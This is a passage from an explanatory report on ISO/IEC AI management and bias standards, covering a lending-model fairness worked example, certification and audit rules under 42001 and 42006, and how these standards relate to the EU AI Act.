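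The lender now has to treat the bias. The draft's techniques include collecting more representative data, checking for features that stand in for gender, and training separate models for different groups. The last option could break anti-discrimination law in some countries, so the lender instead adds data on female borrowers and retrains the model with two objectives, reducing errors and bringing the approval rates closer together.

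The lender then retests the model on new applicants, with the same numbers of men and women as before and the same shares who would repay. The model approves 2,880 men (48%) and 1,640 women (41%), a ratio of 0.85, so it passes. With 10,000 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.82 to 0.89. If the lender had tested only 1,000 applicants and found the same rates, the interval would have run from 0.74 to 0.99, and the lender could not have been confident that the model met the minimum.

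The improvement has drawbacks. Of the approved applicants, 170 men (5.9%) and 180 women (11.0%) would default. Both rates are within the limit, but the rate for women is close to it. Among applicants who would repay, the model now approves 91% of women and 77% of men. It used to treat the two groups equally as measured by equality of opportunity, but it now disadvantages men, with a ratio of 0.85.

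A manager with the authority to do so accepts the remaining risk, as 42001 requires. The lender decides to check the approval rates every month and to repeat the full test if the ratio falls below 0.82. An auditor could then see these records:

| Step | Record | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Possible harm to women who apply for loans | 42001, 6.1.4 and 8.4 |
| Risk assessment | Method, criteria and level of risk | 42001, 6.1.1, 6.1.2 and 8.2 |
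| Choice of measure | Reasons for demographic parity and the limits | TS 12791, if adopted |
| First test | Measures and criteria | 42001, A.6.2.4 |
| First test | Test plan and completion report, with the ratio of 0.70 | TS 12791, if adopted |
| Treatment | Statement of applicability, treatment plan and results | 42001, 6.1.3 and 8.3 |
| Retest and monitoring | Ratio of 0.85, default rates, monthly figures | 42001, 8.3 and 9.1 |
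| Acceptance | The manager's approval | 42001, 6.1.3 |

The lender chose both the measure (demographic parity) and the threshold (0.80). If it used 42001 without TS 12791, it would still have to document both, but no provision would explicitly require it to explain why it chose them.

### Language models and agents

The method in the lending example works less well for a chatbot, which has no approval rate to compare. The final draft of TS 12791 has only one sentence on testing generative AI for bias. It recommends existing benchmarks such as BBQ (a set of questions that tests for social stereotypes) and pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

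*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider gap. It finds that 42001, 23894 and similar frameworks typically don't provide a common set of measures for language models, AI agents and systems that handle several kinds of media. The paper's framework scores a system from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, including robustness, fairness and oversight. It also sets some fixed limits, such as a score of 0 for safety if the system's unsafe-action rate is 20% or more, however well it does on other safety tests.

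A company could use these measures for control A.6.2.4. Their fixed limits would make its results easier to compare with another company's than a limit it set itself, like the lender's 0.80. But Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework in actual deployments, and a limit of 20% would be far too loose for an agent that can make payments.

### A certified law firm

A company can build a certified AI management system around principles from outside the standards, as the Australian law firm Clayton Utz did. *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) reports that the firm started from the Australian government's AI ethics principles, adapted them to legal work, and turned them into specific actions, performance indicators and a governance framework. According to the article, the certificate recognises the firm's governance structures,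 its assignment of responsibility for AI systems and its risk management.

One of the government's principles is reliability and safety. Simon Newcomb, the firm's head of AI, linked it to the risk of AI making mistakes in legal advice. The firm's policy is to base queries on reliable sources, check citations, take responsibility for the output and tell colleagues when AI was involved. Like the lender, the firm turned a general aim into a concrete check, but for a firm that mainly uses AI, the check is a lawyer reading the text rather than a statistical test.

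In the interview, So mentions no WG 3 document. This is only weak evidence that the firm didn't use any, since an interview in the legal trade press would probably leave out technical reports anyway. The firm's focus on checking AI output suggests that 42105, on human oversight, would be more useful to it than the documents on bias or neural networks. Those would be more useful to an AI developer, which can change the model and its training data.

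## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show about the AI systems themselves?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an independent body audited an organisation's AI management system and found that it met the standard. It does not show that any particular model is fair, robust or safe. A certified organisation must do some work that helps it find and fix problems in its AI systems, but it largely decides which systems the certificate covers and how well they have to perform.

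### How certification works

A company chooses what its certificate will cover. Clause 4.3 of 42001 requires it to set the boundaries of its AI management system after considering its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties. The scope can be only part of an organisation, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. A bank could include its customer service chatbot and leave out its fraud detection model. No clause requires a company to include its riskiest systems, so customers should read the scope before they rely on a certificate.

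ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine a sample of records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. The company must correct any major failures before it can get the certificate, but it only needs a plan for correcting minor ones. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

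Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). A developer could replace its model several times between audits. The certificate has to identify the version of the company's statement of applicability, which lists its controls, but doesn't have to identify the version of any model.

This last rule comes from 42006, the standard for bodies that certify against 42001, which SC 42 published in July 2025. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) also sets these conditions:

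- Each auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training.
- The audit team as a whole must have the expertise to cover the AI systems in the scope.
- The certification body cannot advise its clients on AI management, carry out their internal audits or outsource the certification work.
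- A team leader normally needs experience from three supervised 42001 audits, but during a transition period that runs until 2027, three information security audits can count instead.

One year of AI experience isn't much for someone who has to judge how a company tests a large language model, so a lot depends on the rest of the team.

Auditors may also have limited access to the AI system. Before the audit, the certification body asks the company what it can't show auditors because it is confidential. ISO gives source code and raw data as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the company adequately without this material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. A company can therefore get a certificate without any auditor having seen its code or training data.

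National accreditation bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany and UKAS in the United Kingdom, assess certification bodies and can use 42006 to do so. ISO does not require accreditation, and companies could get certificates for a year and a half before 42006 existed. A careful buyer would therefore check who issued a certificate, when, and whether the issuer was accredited for 42001 at the time.

### What the auditors test

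Auditors check the management system against 42001 and against the company's own policies, procedures and controls. They can therefore test whether the company follows a WG 3 document, such as 23894, only if the company has adopted it.

WG 3 also influences audits indirectly, through what auditors have to know. Under 42006, an audit team must collectively understand risk management and bias in AI, and ISO names 23894 and TR 24027. It also gives TR 24028, the overview of trustworthiness that 42001 leaves out, as an example of a source on good practice. An auditor who knows TR 24027 will probably ask better questions about training data, but must still base any finding of failure on 42001 or the company's own rules.

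### Does a good process mean a good AI system?

The main criticism of 42001 certificates is that they attest to processes, while customers and the people affected by AI care about the results. According to Dhiman, 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves context, contracts or the law to define which risks are high or unacceptable.

Suppose two certified companies sell software that looks for fractures in X-rays, and both products find 88% of them. The first company set itself a minimum of 95% and has to deal with the shortfall, while the second set a minimum of 85%, which its product meets. Both companies can keep their certificates, and a hospital can't learn from the certificates that both products miss 12% of fractures.

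According to its introduction, ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation "generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". That evidence concerns the organisation rather than its AI systems. Certificates must carry a statement that they do not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The second company could truthfully advertise its certified AI management system, but it could not use the certificate to label its X-ray software as certified.

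But 42001 requires more than paperwork. The table shows how strongly it requires each step in testing and correcting an AI system.

| Step | Place in 42001 | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Define tests and criteria | A.6.2.4 | Required, if the control is necessary |
| Evaluate the system against the criteria | B.6.2.4 | Recommended |
| Make sure the system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment | A.6.2.5 | Required, if the control is necessary |
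| Monitor the performance of the running system | A.6.2.6 | Recommended, within a control |
| Monitor whether controls work | 8.1 | Required |
| Check whether risk treatments work | 8.3 | Required |
| Correct failures and deal with their causes | 10.2 | Required |

Clause 8.3 is the best answer to the critics. If the first company retrains its model to find more fractures, the clause requires it to check whether the retraining worked, which it can hardly do without testing the model. Clause 10.2 requires a company that has failed to meet a requirement to deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check for similar failures elsewhere and review whether its correction worked. Under 42006, the audit team must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

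However, these duties mostly depend on requirements that the company wrote itself. The second X-ray company has nothing to correct, because its product met the limit. Even if a product misses its limit, the company doesn't automatically lose its certificate. Annex B recommends that the company reconsider or manage the deficiencies, and designated managers can accept the risk that remains. Legal duties still apply, because 42001's definition of a requirement includes "obligatory" needs and expectations. A company whose hiring software broke discrimination law would find it hard to argue that it had met all its requirements.

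42001 also lacks a technical taxonomy of AI failures, meaning a structured list of the ways AI systems go wrong. Annex C's risk sources, such as "system life cycle issues", are too broad to serve as one. Annex B mentions some specific problems, including data poisoning and changes in a system's input data over time, but they are scattered through the guidance on different controls. One company could log a chatbot's invented legal citation as a data problem and another as a user error. Both would have an incident log for the auditor, but nobody could compare the logs or easily notice that both companies had left out a whole type of failure.

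### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act is the hardest test for 42001, because it regulates AI systems as products. It came into force in August 2024 and sets its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers of these systems have to meet requirements including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They also need a quality management system, and each AI system has to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market.

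In 2023, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, compared the international standards then under consideration with the draft AI Act. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues found that the standards partially covered the Act's requirements. They expected European standards to fill many of the gaps.

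The JRC was more critical in October 2024, in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Its main objection was that the Act is about risks to individuals, while ISO and IEC's existing work, which by then included 23894 and 42001, defines risk differently and tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The JRC also wants standards that cover AI systems and products as well as organisations, and it rules out guidance-only documents as a basis for presumption of conformity.

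The two standards therefore fail to give a presumption of conformity with the Act for partly different reasons. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it could not give one even if its definition of risk matched the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but they cover how a company manages itself, whereas the Act requires the AI system to have certain properties.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk and impact assessments to cover consequences for people, and it allows the harm-based definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51. A company could therefore build its whole risk process around harm to people and still conform, so the charge that 42001 protects only organisations is too strong.

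But 42001 doesn't require a company to give people any particular level of protection. European standards may not set many numerical limits either, since JRC accepts that no standard can prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. JRC instead asks for standards that require providers to show that their chosen measures and thresholds are appropriate and effective. The second X-ray company would have to justify its 85% under such a rule, whereas 42001 only requires it to set a limit and act on it. This is probably the most important gap between 42001 and the Act, and it would remain even if every company adopted the Guide 51 definition.

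The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly states that 42001 helps an organisation set up an AI management system, but that its goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires.

### The position in late 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard as well. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved it without changes on 13 March 2026. The standards bodies of 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This is a common procedure. The European AI committee, JTC 21 of CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, had 11 published documents by June 2025, and most of them came from ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025). (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which follows the committee's work.)

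The new status does not make 42001 a harmonised standard, so it has no effect under the AI Act. The foreword of the Slovenian edition of EN ISO/IEC 42001 mentions neither the Act nor a request from the Commission. A company with a 42001 certificate still has to show separately that its high-risk systems comply with the Act. Much of its documentation, such as test records and impact assessments, could help.

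JTC 21 is writing its own standards for the Act. In 2024 it declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports. It also started a separate standard for the quality management system that the Act requires. The committee finished a draft of the risk management standard, prEN 18228, in December 2025, then sent it to the Commission with a revised scope before opening it to public comment, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

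Europe has not turned away from WG 3 altogether. Filip listed three WG 3 projects with European involvement in October 2024:

- The standard on AI that nudges people's behaviour (25029) began in JTC 21 and became a joint project led by ISO.
- The transparency taxonomy (12792) went through parallel ballots at ISO and CEN.
- The specification on treating bias (TS 12791) got a longer timetable so that it could have a second ballot together with JTC 21.

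The transparency taxonomy may be the most useful of these for the AI Act. While it was still a draft, the JRC thought it could become a solid foundation if it adequately covered risks to individuals and society. A European standard could then add requirements, such as what information a provider must give its customers. The JRC also suggested building on ISO and IEC's work on robustness. In this way, WG 3's documents could influence how companies comply with EU law, even if none of them gives a presumption of conformity.

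The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. According to Dhiman, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The December 2027 date applies to systems that assess creditworthiness, like the one in the lending example.

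### Towards assessing AI systems

SC 42 has begun work on assessing AI systems themselves. In October 2024 it approved a joint working group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's resolutions. The group is writing ISO/IEC 42007, on how to develop and run conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. A scheme sets out what assessors examine, which requirements they use and how they check that those requirements are met. The draft came out in August 2026 and was open for public comment until 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

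ISO/IEC 42007 will provide only what ISO calls "a high-level framework and guidance". Anyone who uses it to set up a scheme for medical chatbots, for example, will still need a list of requirements for the chatbots to meet. WG 3 could supply one if it acts on Filip's call for standards with verifiable requirements.

WG 3 has also started a preliminary project on "trustworthiness fact labels" (42117). The name suggests something like the nutrition table on food packaging, with information on characteristics such as robustness or transparency. In October 2024 the project was at a very early stage and had held one meeting in the previous six months. Filip described it then as a place to brainstorm ideas for labels and pass them on to CASCO.

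A 42001 certificate could still be useful in certifying AI systems themselves. According to ISO, a body that certifies products can take an existing 42001 certificate into account to avoid testing the same thing twice. For example, an assessor of a medical chatbot could rely on the certificate for evidence about the developer's processes and spend the time saved testing the chatbot's answers.

WG 3 can't require an audit in anything it writes for such schemes. Under ISO and IEC's neutrality principle, a standard with requirements for a product, process or organisation must work equally well whether the supplier, the customer or an independent body checks conformity, so the committee that writes the requirements can't decide who does the checking. ISO/IEC 17007, ISO's guidance for standards writers, similarly separates the requirements for the object under assessment from the methods and rules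 for assessing it. The neutrality principle is also why SC 42 put the rules for certification bodies in 42006 rather than 42001.

WG 3 applied the principle to its project on nudging. The original scope included processes for self-assessment or third-party audits "to build a trustworthy ecosystem". WG 3 deleted this passage in October 2024, and Filip gave neutrality as the reason. The new scope still includes requirements for designing responsible nudging.

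The neutrality principle allows requirements as strict and testable as a committee wants, so it doesn't explain why so much of WG 3's work is guidance. For example, WG 3 could require a developer to test a system on every group of people it is meant to serve and publish the error rate for each. The developer, a customer or an independent body could each check whether this was done.
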